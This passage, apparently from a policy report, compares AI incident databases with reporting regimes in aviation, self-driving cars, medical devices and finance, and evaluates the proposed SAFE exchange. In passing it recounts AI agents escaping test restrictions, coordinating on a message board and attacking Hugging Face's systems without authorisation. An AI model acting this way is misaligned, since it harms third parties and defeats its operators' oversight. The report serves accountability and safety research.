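Most of these would have helped in 2026. A near-miss rule that covered testing would have applied to the visa applications and probably to the message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in May. With better tracing, Hugging Face might have known whose agents were responsible for an attack before reporting it to the police. Rules on preserving data would have helped METR's investigators, who had to use a copy that OpenAI made of the message board a week after the attack.

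A near-miss rule would also produce many more reports. Agents try to get around restrictions often enough that, under a loose definition, reviewers could miss the serious cases among the minor ones. Ziosi and colleagues already list how to triage incident information among California's early decisions. A state could start with a narrow trigger, such as an agent reaching the internet or an outside system without permission, and widen it once its staff could keep up with the reports.

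The safe harbour matters most for near misses. When an agent escapes but harms nobody, the developer may be the only one who knows. Hugging Face, by contrast, detected the attack on its own systems and would have announced it whatever OpenAI did.

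## Public AI incident databases compiled from news reports

Governments keep developers' incident reports confidential, so the public mostly learns about AI failures from journalists, victims and lawsuits. Three free databases collect these accounts. The AI Incident Database (AIID), which the researcher Sean McGregor began in 2018, depends on volunteers and human editors. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort the news. An independent editorial team keeps the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository in a Google spreadsheet.

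### From news story to entry

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database (AIID) a news article, court filing or social media post. By mid-2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). 123 named contributors had sent 84% of them, and most of these contributors submit articles they happen to read.

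An editor then decides whether the article describes an incident. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or near harm, and at least one adequate source. Editors must also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If a lawyer's AI tool invents a court case, that counts as an incident if the lawyer files the draft in court, but not if the lawyer deletes the case from the draft first.

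Editors add every later article about the same event, including news of a lawsuit or recall, to the same entry. They write a title and a description of about 500 characters, then tag the alleged developer, the alleged user, those harmed and the AI system.

The OECD monitor starts with Event Registry, a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the next steps:

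1. A small language model discards groups of articles that seem irrelevant.
2. A larger model labels each remaining group an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to harm) or unrelated.
3. The models label each article separately, and the most common label wins.
4. Another model writes a summary from three articles by highly ranked news outlets.
5. The same model compares the new entry with the ten most similar old ones and merges any that match.

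The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to become separate entries. If a newspaper reports a crash in March and the victim's lawsuit in September, the monitor may count two incidents where the AI Incident Database counts one.

According to *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), AIAAIC's editors assess each report's relevance, impact and credibility, and how much coverage the event received. They exclude some subjects, such as artificial general intelligence.

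### Who can correct an entry, and how far the databases agree

Anyone can submit material to the AIID or AIAAIC, and both review it before publication, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). A company that disputes an entry can send in its own account, but the editors decide whether to change the entry. AIAAIC also lets some users comment on or edit its spreadsheet. The OECD is still developing a way for outsiders to submit incidents. It does not verify the articles it uses, and its model writes the summary when the entry first appears, so the summary may never include a newspaper's later correction.

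In mid-2026 the AIID had 1,460 incidents, and the OECD monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) puts AIAAIC's total at more than 4,500 reports, but several reports can concern the same incident.

The best evidence on overlap comes from *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which merged the three databases as they stood in September 2026 and found 9,001 separate incidents since 2016. The two edited databases, the AIID and AIAAIC, together supplied 2,872. The OECD monitor added 6,129 that neither of them had, or 68% of the total. That share may be somewhat too high, because the researchers told the language model that merged the records to keep them separate when in doubt. The totals don't show how many of the 2,872 were missing from the OECD monitor.

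The gap looks even wider for incidents involving children. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 such incidents: 1,143 from the OECD, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. They removed duplicates, so the AIID may hold more than 47.

Researchers also dispute how the databases assign responsibility. When hackers exploited an AI system at Meta, the AIID listed both the hackers and Meta as deployers of the system. Allmendinger and colleagues applied the definitions in the EU's AI Act instead of using such labels. Any ranking of companies by number of incidents depends on choices like this.

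### An entry about a warehouse robot

On 5 December 2018, a machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, which contains the main ingredient of pepper spray. According to news reports, 24 workers went to hospital, one in critical condition, and another 30 were treated at the scene. The AI Incident Database (AIID) lists the accident as Incident 2.

The articles gave the date, the place, the injuries and the company that used the machine, but not its maker, so Allmendinger and colleagues had to record the maker as unknown. Investigators called the machine only "an automated machine", and none of the passages the study quotes explains what AI it used, if any. Under the current guide, an editor would need a source for the machine's use of AI before accepting the entry.

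News reports seldom give an outsider enough to fill in:

- the version of the software and its settings
- the tools and permissions the system had
- the log of its actions and reasoning
- any near misses before the accident
- whether a person approved the action or could have stopped it
- whether the repair worked, and where the same fault remains.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compiles 487 records on AI agents from public disclosures, and the agent's access to tools is unknown in every one. These disclosures also gave too little information about how much authority the agents had, whether anyone could undo their actions, and how much money the victims lost.

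### What never reaches the press

According to Mengesha and colleagues, an event must meet six conditions to enter a database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, keep a record and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition.

Small differences at each hurdle compound. Suppose a shocking chatbot reply has a 90% chance of passing each of the six hurdles, while an unfair credit score has a 60% chance. The chatbot reply gets into the database 53% of the time and the credit score about 5% of the time. If the two were equally common, the database would contain about 11 chatbot cases for every credit case. Someone refused a loan may never learn that an algorithm made the decision, in which case the incident fails at the second hurdle.

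These databases usually miss events inside companies because nobody reports them. No press-based database could have included the message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in May 2026 until the company disclosed it, after the attack on Hugging Face.

The AIID accepts near misses only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. For example, it counts an event where a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot, but usually not one where the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, even though an engineer would want to know about both.

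### Why rising counts are hard to interpret

The AIID grew by about 14 incidents a month between September 2023 and May 2024, and by about 32 a month from then until October 2025. The rate may have risen because AI systems did more harm, more people used them, journalists paid more attention, or volunteers submitted more articles.

The OECD's figures show the same difficulty. Its count rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). The OECD has also observed that incidents get more coverage than they used to but make up a smaller share of all AI news.

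Counts can also fall when press attention fades, since journalists may stop covering ordinary failures as AI becomes routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which uses AIID data to study insurance for AI agents, suggests that this growing underreporting far outweighs the effect of extra publicity. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) adds Google search trends to its model to try to separate attention from risk, and corrects for the delay between an event and its first report.

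Mengesha and colleagues tested how much researchers can learn from counting entries about chatbots that encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it. They found two matching AIID entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 2024 entries covered two cases, while the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the 2025 entries concerned individual people, and nearly all the cases came from entries that each covered many conversations. The researchers then estimated how many people had sought this kind of help from chatbots. From this estimate, they concluded that use had grown faster than harm, so chatbots had become safer per conversation even though total harm rose.

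That conclusion depends on rough estimates of use, but it shows why the number of entries alone is a poor measure of safety. Atherton and McGregor themselves warn researchers not to treat the AIID's counts as safety rates.

### What the databases are good for

The databases are more useful for finding patterns. Jiao and colleagues found that harm to children appeared alongside poor deployment, weak governance and misuse more often than alongside defects in the AI model. In one case, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The mistake was ordinary, but nobody had checked it before the police responded. The researchers call their findings about causes provisional because the people classifying the incidents agreed only moderately with each other.

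*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) used the AIID to study who takes responsibility after AI does harm. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, credits the database with helping *The Guardian* report on the "industrial scale" of deepfake fraud and with laying some of the groundwork for the OECD's reporting form.

Researchers can also use an independent record to check what companies disclose. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that the companies involved had described in filings for American investors. For half of the incidents, the companies did not mention that type of risk in their filings before or after the incident. They mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms such as disinformation and damage to the news media. For instance, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent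 Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, mentioned no risk of that type in its filings.

The companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents in their filings. They have to tell investors about business risks, and a Turkish newspaper's losses may not count as a risk to the company's business.

An independent record would remain useful even if governments improved compulsory reporting. It can include harm caused by small companies, police forces and individual users, and its editors can publish without anyone's consent. Outsiders could also use it to check official figures for gaps. They would have reason to question California's annual report, for example, if it showed no incidents in a year when the press had described several that met the legal definition.

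A database compiled from news reports can't replace official data. McGregor told Bloomberg Government that people trust aviation more because the government collects accident data and knows how safe flying is per mile. Without similar figures for AI, he argued, the public will blame responsible companies for the harm that the least responsible one causes. News reports can't supply those figures because companies hold most of the data on how much people use their systems.

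### Victims, accused companies and copied attacks

These databases expose few business secrets, since the press has already published the material, but they can make a victim easier to find. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to describe victims by group first, and to leave out a name that adds nothing. An entry about a scam should therefore say "elderly scam victims", even if a local newspaper named one of them. This protects victims only partly, because editors also save the full text of the article, and anyone who opens it can read the name.

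Editors protect accused companies mainly through cautious wording. They write "allegedly" while a claim remains unproven, even after a settlement in which the company admits nothing. The guide gives the example of Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm that filed an emergency bankruptcy motion containing AI-generated errors. Editors may name the firm, but they must not use its client list to guess which company made the AI tool. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, they should revise or remove the entry.

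These rules probably protect companies better than the OECD's automatic summaries do, though they depend on an editor noticing the later report. In a search by name, a company can still look worse than it is just because it sells more products or attracts more journalists.

An article about a scam or cyberattack may also give someone else the idea. The AIID normally doesn't count a security flaw as an incident unless someone has exploited it, but that rule is based on what counts as harm, not on what might help an attacker. Most of the danger already exists once the article is public, but the database adds to it by making similar methods easier to find together.

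### Proposals for getting more than news reports

McGregor had hoped companies and governments would contribute their own incident data. Eight years later, he concedes that this has not happened as he hoped. He says companies hold back because they fear creating evidence for lawsuits. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending.

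In June 2026 he advised companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. He advised governments to begin with AI security incidents, label them clearly as such, and widen the scope once they have the staff and systems to handle more. He expects this to meet less resistance than a general register of harm, because governments have shared information about software vulnerabilities for decades.

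This advice is realistic, but the public would learn much less under it, because a company could follow it fully without publishing anything. A security register would also omit the case of the student in handcuffs, since nobody had attacked the weapons detector.

The Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University, wants governments to collect far more than New York's RAISE Act requires. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that training compute is a poor guide to the risks of agents. They would base coverage on how independently an agent acts, where people use it and which tools it has.

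They also want reports from the whole supply chain, because the developer of an openly released model can't see what happens on other people's computers. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, the model's developer might have nothing to report.

Matias and Zhang are right about coverage, and the findings on children support them, since many of those harms arose from how people used a system. But they would ask schools, hospitals and small businesses to file reports, and many of these have no AI specialist. The Lab therefore also calls for common standards for reports and investigations, strong rules on conflicts of interest, and infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper.

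## Safety reports in aviation, self-driving cars and medical devices

Incident databases compiled from news reports rarely include accounts by the people who made the mistakes. Aviation programs in the United States have collected such accounts for fifty years by promising not to reveal who wrote them. Makers of self-driving cars and medical devices must report to US regulators under their own names, and the public has sometimes seen only part of those reports.

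### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but nobody had a system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

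The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started an incident-reporting programme in May 1975. It offered to waive disciplinary action against people who promptly reported an incident, and against others involved in it. The waiver did not cover crimes, accidents, reckless operation, wilful misconduct or gross negligence.

The offer did not win much trust. Writing as a director of the system that replaced the FAA's, Reynard recalls in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that people in aviation soon had misgivings about giving sensitive reports to the agency that could punish them. Aero Crew News' *NASA's ASRS* compares it to confessing a crime to the police, and says people overwhelmingly did not report. Neither account gives a number, so it is hard to tell how much of the later growth came from changing who received the reports.

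The FAA asked NASA to take over because NASA does aviation research but cannot fine a pilot or suspend a licence. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to Billings. The FAA still helps to pay for it, but the two are kept separate because NASA holds the reports and says it does not let its analysts or managers have continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

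### The identity strip and the 10-day rule

Each report form has a strip at the top for the reporter's name and address. Two analysts screen every report within five working days, and an analyst who needs more detail can call the reporter while NASA still has the strip. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and sends it back without keeping a copy. Analysts also remove the names of people and companies and anything that identifies the aircraft. Once the finished record is in the database, NASA destroys the original report, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

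The reporter needs the strip because the FAA may learn of the same event from someone else, such as an air traffic controller. The pilot can then produce the strip to prove that he or she filed a report. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if:

1. the violation was inadvertent
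2. it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacked competence or qualifications
3. the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years
4. the pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a commercial pilot and former United Nations official, describes using the system. He had flown briefly into restricted airspace because another radio call drowned out the part of a controller's message that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". The incident had no consequences, but another pilot could mishear the same words in heavier traffic, and only Accascina could explain what he thought he had heard.

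Reynard distinguishes transactional immunity, which spares the reporter a penalty, from use immunity, which stops the FAA from using the report itself as evidence. A federal regulation has guaranteed use immunity since 1979. A pilot who reports after the ten-day deadline loses transactional immunity but keeps use immunity. Reynard thinks a reporting system could succeed without transactional immunity but not without use immunity.

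Neither confidentiality nor the waiver covers accidents or crimes. NASA passes those reports to investigators with the reporter's name attached. The FAA narrowed the waiver in July 1979 after a dispute over whether reporters should have one at all. Reynard argues that the broader version would eventually have ended the scheme, because the public expected the FAA to enforce its rules.

### What NASA publishes, and what the count can't show

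Anyone can search NASA's *ASRS Database Online* and read the reporters' own accounts with identifying details removed. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter, *Callback*, and sends alerts about urgent hazards to whoever can fix them. After one alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles International Airport, an airport representative promised to enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway.

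NASA can't order repairs, so it relies on the people who receive its alerts to act. It issued 130 alerts in the first quarter. Billings records replies to 108 of them and action under way on 70.

Fewer than 20% of reports enter the public database, according to FAA's *Business Rules*, though NASA keeps a broad classification of all of them. NASA does not verify the reports, and Reynard notes that analysts may not contact other people to confirm or refute one. A pilot can therefore blame a controller without anyone asking the controller for their account.

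The FAA says that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality since NASA took charge. Reports rose from about 400 a month at the start to 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and said it generally received over 10,000 a month.

More people fly than in 1976, online forms are easier to send, and NASA encourages reports with the slogan "When in Doubt, Fill it Out!", so the 25-fold rise in reports does not mean that flying has become 25 times as dangerous. Several people may also report the same event, though NASA combines their accounts into one database record. The largest recent change was a fall from 107,879 reports in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic.

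The count can badly mislead. Suppose pilots make 1,000 reportable errors in one year and report 20% of them, then make 800 the next year and report 40%. Reports would rise from 200 to 320, an increase of 60%, even though errors fell by 20%.

A fall in the number of reports can be just as hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which runs a separate reporting programme for charter airlines and similar operators, received 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that the weather, better safety or lower participation might explain the drop. Telling these explanations apart would require a count of errors that does not depend on voluntary reporting.

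### Crash reports for self-driving cars

In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, issued a Standing General Order requiring companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed. The order applies only if the system was in use during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA publishes the reports with the company's name.

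The public can see the vehicle's make and model, the month and city of the crash, the road conditions, the vehicle's speed before the crash, what it hit and the worst reported injury. NHTSA removes personal details such as the exact address. The company may ask NHTSA to treat three other fields as confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions the system was built for, and the narrative, a written account of what happened.

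Tesla asked for all three to be kept confidential in its 2025 reports, including those on its new robotaxis in Austin, Texas. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, let the public read its narratives. Here is how the public report of an invented robotaxi crash would look if the robotaxi's owner followed Tesla's practice.

| Field | Invented public entry |
|---|---|
| Month and place | October 2025, Phoenix, Arizona |
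| Automated system | In use |
| Robotaxi's movement | Stopped, 0 mph |
| Other vehicle | Passenger car |
| Damage to the robotaxi | Rear |
| Worst injury | Minor |
| Software version | Withheld |
| Operating in intended conditions | Withheld |
| Narrative | Withheld |

The robotaxi may have been waiting at a red light when a driver looking at a phone ran into it, or it may have braked hard on an open road because its software misidentified a plastic bag as a child, leaving the driver behind no time to stop. Every public field fits both accounts. The software needs repair only in the second case, but a reader who counts crashes will treat the two as equal.

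Without the software version, an outsider also could not tell that five similar crashes had followed the same update. When *The Washington Post* went to court for withheld crash data, Tesla argued in 2025 that competitors could use the data to judge how well each version of its software performed. That is a real form of strategic leakage, but customers would want to know the same thing. NHTSA could meet some of the concern by publishing a code for each version, so that readers could group crashes without learning what had changed.

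One weakness of a published narrative is that the company writes it. But if outsiders can read it, they can check it against a passenger's account, a police report or a video, any of which may contradict it. Waymo also publishes the distance its cars travel without a human driver, so outsiders can calculate crash rates.

NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies had five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash whose only serious consequence was a towed vehicle, and they had to report minor crashes involving self-driving cars only if property damage exceeded $1,000. A company's reported total could therefore fall in the second half of 2025 without its cars becoming safer.

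Totals are a poor way to compare companies. A carmaker whose vehicles automatically send it data learns of crashes that another carmaker would hear about only if a customer complained.

### The stapler reports surgeons could not read

Medical device makers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. The FDA puts individual reports in a public database called MAUDE, which doctors and researchers search for signs of a faulty product. But from the late 1990s, the FDA let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of familiar problems instead, and it kept those summaries out of MAUDE.

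The exemption from filing duplicate reports made sense for FDA reviewers, who learn little from the thousandth report of the same known fault and can read a spreadsheet faster than a thousand forms. But it also kept the information out of public view.

In 2016, most reports of problems with surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue inside the body, went to the hidden database. Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News reported in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices* (2019) that MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions that year, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. A surgeon who searched MAUDE would have seen fewer than one in every hundred of that year's reports.

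In March 2019 the FDA counted about 41,000 individual reports on staplers and staples between 2011 and March 2018, including 366 deaths. For an expert meeting that May, it extended the count to the end of 2018 and added the summaries, which brought the total to about 110,000 reports, including about 98,000 of malfunctions and 412 of deaths. Most of the deaths had already been public, but surgeons had no sense of how often the device failed. Knowing that might have led them to keep a second stapler ready or sew by hand.

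The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the old summaries, which covered more than five million incidents across many kinds of device. In 2021 it put staplers for internal use under stricter rules. Manufacturers can still summarise many malfunctions under a newer programme, which keeps the reduction in paperwork. Those summaries appear in MAUDE with the number of events each one covers, which removes most of the secrecy.

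FDA staff had been able to read these reports for years, but the stricter rules came only after a journalist made the numbers public. The FDA may have been planning stricter rules anyway, but the timing suggests that outside readers helped bring them about.

### How report cards changed whom surgeons treated

Publishing results can also make people behave worse. New York began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital in December 1990, and had to release figures for individual surgeons after the newspaper *Newsday* won a lawsuit. Pennsylvania began publishing its own report cards in 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see signs of risk that the formulas leave out, so the easiest way to improve a score may be to turn away a very sick patient.

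Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite (2003) tested for this in *Is More Information Better?*, using records between 1987 and 1994 from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans. They compared the changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in states that had no report cards, so that nationwide improvements in surgery would cancel out.

The researchers followed two groups of patients, those who had bypass surgery and everyone who had a heart attack. Surgeons can choose whom they operate on but have no control over who has a heart attack. If they were avoiding sick patients, the bypass group should therefore have become healthier on average while the heart attack group did not. The researchers measured how ill patients were by their hospital use and spending in the year before treatment.

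Bypass patients in the two states did become healthier by this measure, relative to heart attack patients. Hospitals and patients also became better matched, with sicker patients more likely to go to teaching hospitals. But surgeons performed more operations overall, mainly on healthier people, and costs rose. Sicker heart attack patients had worse outcomes, including more heart failure and repeat heart attacks. The researchers concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

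Peterson and colleagues (1998) had reached a more favorable conclusion. They found that deaths after bypass surgery among older patients fell by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. They also found no sign that more New Yorkers were leaving the state for surgery. Dranove and colleagues responded to the first finding that deaths among surgical patients will fall if surgeons operate on healthier people, even if the surgery itself doesn't improve.

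That objection is strong, but it does not settle the dispute, because hospital spending in the previous year is only a rough guide to how ill someone is and the study covers only the first few years in two states. Surgeons and hospitals may have needed longer to learn from their scores. However, a survey in Pennsylvania supports the worry about selection. Schneider and Epstein (1996) found that 63% of heart surgeons there said they had become less willing to operate on the most severely ill patients.

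An AI company with a public incident score might similarly run fewer difficult security tests, to give its agents fewer chances to escape. It might also turn away hospitals and other customers where mistakes are more likely to hurt someone. Adjusting the score for the number and difficulty of the tests would reduce the temptation, but New York's experience suggests that the adjustment would always be incomplete.

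### SAFE, the AI industry's proposed version

On 4 August 2026, less than three weeks after Hugging Face announced the attack by OpenAI's agents, a group of companies proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a reporting scheme modelled on NASA's. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the drafters. SAFE would collect confidential reports of security incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them. The coalition behind it, the Open Secure AI Alliance, still lists the scheme as a request for comments in *AI security has to be built in the open*.

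Members would have to report an AI system that gets into someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the probing is unauthorised. They would also have to report certain near misses and keep the agents' prompts, transcripts, tool calls and permissions. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), a member would have to report an incident even if its agent had treated the target as a simulation.

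The draft gives members four business days to send SAFE a first confidential report, 30 days to publish a preliminary account where appropriate, and 90 days to provide an update on repairs. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.

If these deadlines had applied to OpenAI from 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, SAFE would have received a report by 24 July. The public would have received a preliminary account by 19 August, a week before OpenAI published its technical report. The near-miss rule might have achieved more, because a report in late May about the agents' message board, if SAFE's final definition covered it, would have come more than six weeks before the attack.

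SAFE is less like NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) than its sponsors suggest. The Linux Foundation describes ASRS as a system for analysing and responding to flight accidents, but NASA passes accident reports to other agencies with the names attached. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the software around an agent could serve as its flight recorder. Accident investigators use flight recorders, whereas NASA's analysts read what pilots choose to tell them and do not investigate. Most of the events on SAFE's list of those that must be reported resemble the accidents and crimes that aviation keeps out of its confidential system.

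SAFE would therefore combine two jobs that aviation separates. NASA's approach works well for near misses, but when an agent has broken into another company, an investigator needs to be able to check the developer's account against the logs.

#### When everyone can guess the reporter

A pilot who reports to NASA is hard to identify because thousands of others report too. Airline and air taxi pilots alone sent it 4,695 reports in February 2026, and many could have made the same mistake at the same airport. An AI developer is much easier to identify, because only a handful of companies run security tests with thousands of agents. Readers could guess its name as easily from a SAFE report as from California's anonymised totals.

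De-identification could still protect individual employees. NASA takes reports from individuals, many of whom work for airlines, while SAFE's members are organisations. An AI scheme could accept reports directly from engineers and return their identity strips. Readers would guess the company but might not guess which engineer had reported. This would work better for a fault that hundreds of staff had seen than for a test run by four people, since the employer could question all four.

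The company itself would need legal protection in place of the anonymity that pilots get. The FAA's promise not to use ASRS reports against pilots covers only its own enforcement, but a report is of little use to someone suing a pilot, largely because it no longer names the pilot. An AI company would still be recognisable, so a useful ban on using its reports against it would have to cover private lawsuits as well as regulators. The ban should protect only the report, so that investigators and victims could still use logs and other evidence that existed anyway, much as the FAA can act on what a controller saw.

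SAFE has no formal safe harbour, and an industry body could not create one that binds courts or state officials. Its sponsors are relying on companies' habit of sharing information about cyberattacks. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios there had been "very little pushback". But companies usually share what attackers have done to them, which is easier than admitting what their own agents have done to others. Legislators could provide the missing legal protection through the trial safe harbours GovAI recommends.

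Copying the FAA's waiver exactly would not work. It requires five years without a finding of violation, which is reasonable for one pilot, but a company running tens of thousands of agents might not go a month without one. A better condition would be that the company had reported on time and repaired the fault. SAFE's 90-day update could provide evidence of the repair if someone checked it.

#### Who holds the reports and who learns from them

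SAFE could copy the separation between the organisation that receives reports and the one that punishes. The draft promises that no single vendor or part of the industry will control SAFE's findings. Accascina doubts this is enough, because pilots trust a public body with no commercial interest, and SAFE has no equivalent. Governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". A developer might reasonably hesitate to describe its agents' weaknesses to an exchange built around its suppliers, customers and competitors.

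His proposed rule is "reports confidential, lessons public", with narrow exceptions that expire. The company involved could correct mistakes and point out dangers but would not have the final say on publication. Publishing lessons while keeping reports confidential is the part of NASA's system that AI companies could adopt most easily, since a warning about a faulty test environment is useful without the name of the company that built it. It would also fill a gap in the EU's rules, which, as GovAI observes, do not require developers to share lessons with the rest of the industry.

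For actual break-ins, the vehicle order is a better model than NASA's system because it covers a small number of well-known companies and makes their names public. SAFE could publish the company, the date, the type of system affected and the harm, and let members withhold only fields named in advance, such as working attack instructions. It should also require a narrative written for publication. Otherwise members could withhold the narrative, as Tesla has done, and readers couldn't tell whether a test was badly designed or an agent had ignored its instructions.

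SAFE may eventually need summary reports as well, because agents could produce far more near misses than anyone could review. The stapler case suggests that if members combine a thousand similar events in one report, SAFE should publish that number.

None of this would help much if the main developers stayed out. Cybersecurity Dive pointed out in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores noted another difference from aviation, where a controller can see an aircraft stray off course whether or not the pilot reports it. The FAA's waiver is valuable to pilots because they might be caught even if they don't report. An AI developer whose agent leaves no trace outside the company has much less reason to report in exchange for a similar waiver.

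## Financial reporting: public accounts, delayed trade data and secret bank examinations

Finance gives better evidence of what publication does than aviation or medicine, because economists can observe share prices, trades and deposits before and after a disclosure rule changes. They can often compare the affected companies with unaffected ones. The evidence from aviation and medicine is rough because nobody knows how many mistakes went unreported. American finance also uses several disclosure arrangements. Companies publish their accounts, a market body publishes bond trades but withholds some details, and bank examiners keep most of their findings secret.

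### What shareholders gained from public accounts

Companies on American stock exchanges have had to publish accounts since 1934. Many companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers instead of on an exchange, were exempt until Congress changed the law in 1964. The new law covered those with more than $1 million in assets and, after a transition, at least 500 shareholders. They had to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, publish regular accounts, inform shareholders before votes and disclose insiders' holdings.

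In *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jørgensen (2006) measured the effect by comparing the over-the-counter companies that had been disclosing least with exchange-listed companies, which already followed the rules. They adjusted for company size and for share price relative to book value.

Between when the law was proposed and when it took effect, shares in the most affected companies returned 11.5% to 22.1% more than the comparison group. In the weeks around when a company announced it had begun to comply, its shares returned about 3.5% more than expected. For a company worth $20 million, the first gain would be $2.3 million to $4.4 million and the second about $700,000.

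The longer period includes buying by investors who expected the law to pass, but it also includes the effects of anything else that helped these companies at the time. The shorter period is less affected by other events but misses most of the early buying. On either estimate, Greenstone and colleagues conclude that the benefits to shareholders substantially outweighed the cost of compliance.

A higher share price isn't necessarily a gain for society. The researchers could not tell how much of the shareholders' gain came at the expense of managers and other insiders who found it harder to enrich themselves once outsiders could read the accounts. Share prices also don't measure what a company's competitors learned from its accounts.

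### Proprietary cost

Proprietary cost is the loss a company bears when rivals, customers or suppliers use its published information against it. Suppose a small firm makes a valve for dairies, with sales of €8 million and costs of €6 million, so its accounts show a profit of €2 million. A large manufacturer reads them, sees how profitable dairy valves are and brings out its own. If the small firm has to cut its prices by 10% to keep its customers, its profit falls by 40%, to €1.2 million. A firm that expects this has less reason to develop the valve. Compute records can harm an AI developer in the same way, but they reveal methods as well as profits.

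Companies have a motive to exaggerate this cost, since managers may dislike scrutiny for other reasons. *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019, revised 2025) looks for evidence of the cost in firms' behavior.

The European Union requires limited-liability companies to publish accounts, but each country can let smaller private firms leave out most of the contents. The share of firms that must publish full accounts varies by country and industry, because countries set different size limits and some industries have bigger firms than others. The researchers calculated that share by applying each country's limits to the same Europe-wide mix of firm sizes, so that a boom in one country's industry would not distort the comparison. They then compared these shares with surveys of innovation in up to 26 countries between 2000 and 2018.

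In industries where another 10% of firms had to report, the share of firms that innovated was 5% lower relative to its average. For example, 38% of firms would innovate instead of 40%. The average firm also spent less on innovation, but the industry's total spending did not fall, because a few larger firms spent more, which offset cuts at many smaller ones.

The second test used Germany, which had barely enforced its reporting rules before a reform in 2007. The reform applied only to limited-liability firms, so Breuer and colleagues compared local industries that had many such firms with those that had few. Their sample covered more than 20,000 firms from 2002 to 2013. Fewer firms innovated where the reform had more effect, and this time total local spending also fell. The decline was concentrated in niche markets with only one or two firms, like the valve maker's.

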